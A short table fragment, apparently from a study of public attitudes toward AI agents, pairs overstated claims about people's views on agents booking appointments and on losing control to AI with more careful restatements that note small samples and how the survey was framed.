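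| "Nobody minds an agent booking their appointments." | "None of the 24 volunteers we interviewed objected to the booked check-up, but a sample this small could easily miss an uncommon objection, and one person in our online survey did object." |
| "Almost half of people are afraid of losing control to AI." | "Losing control came up in 45% of replies to a negative story and 30% of replies to a positive one. We did not ask anyone who had read neither." |
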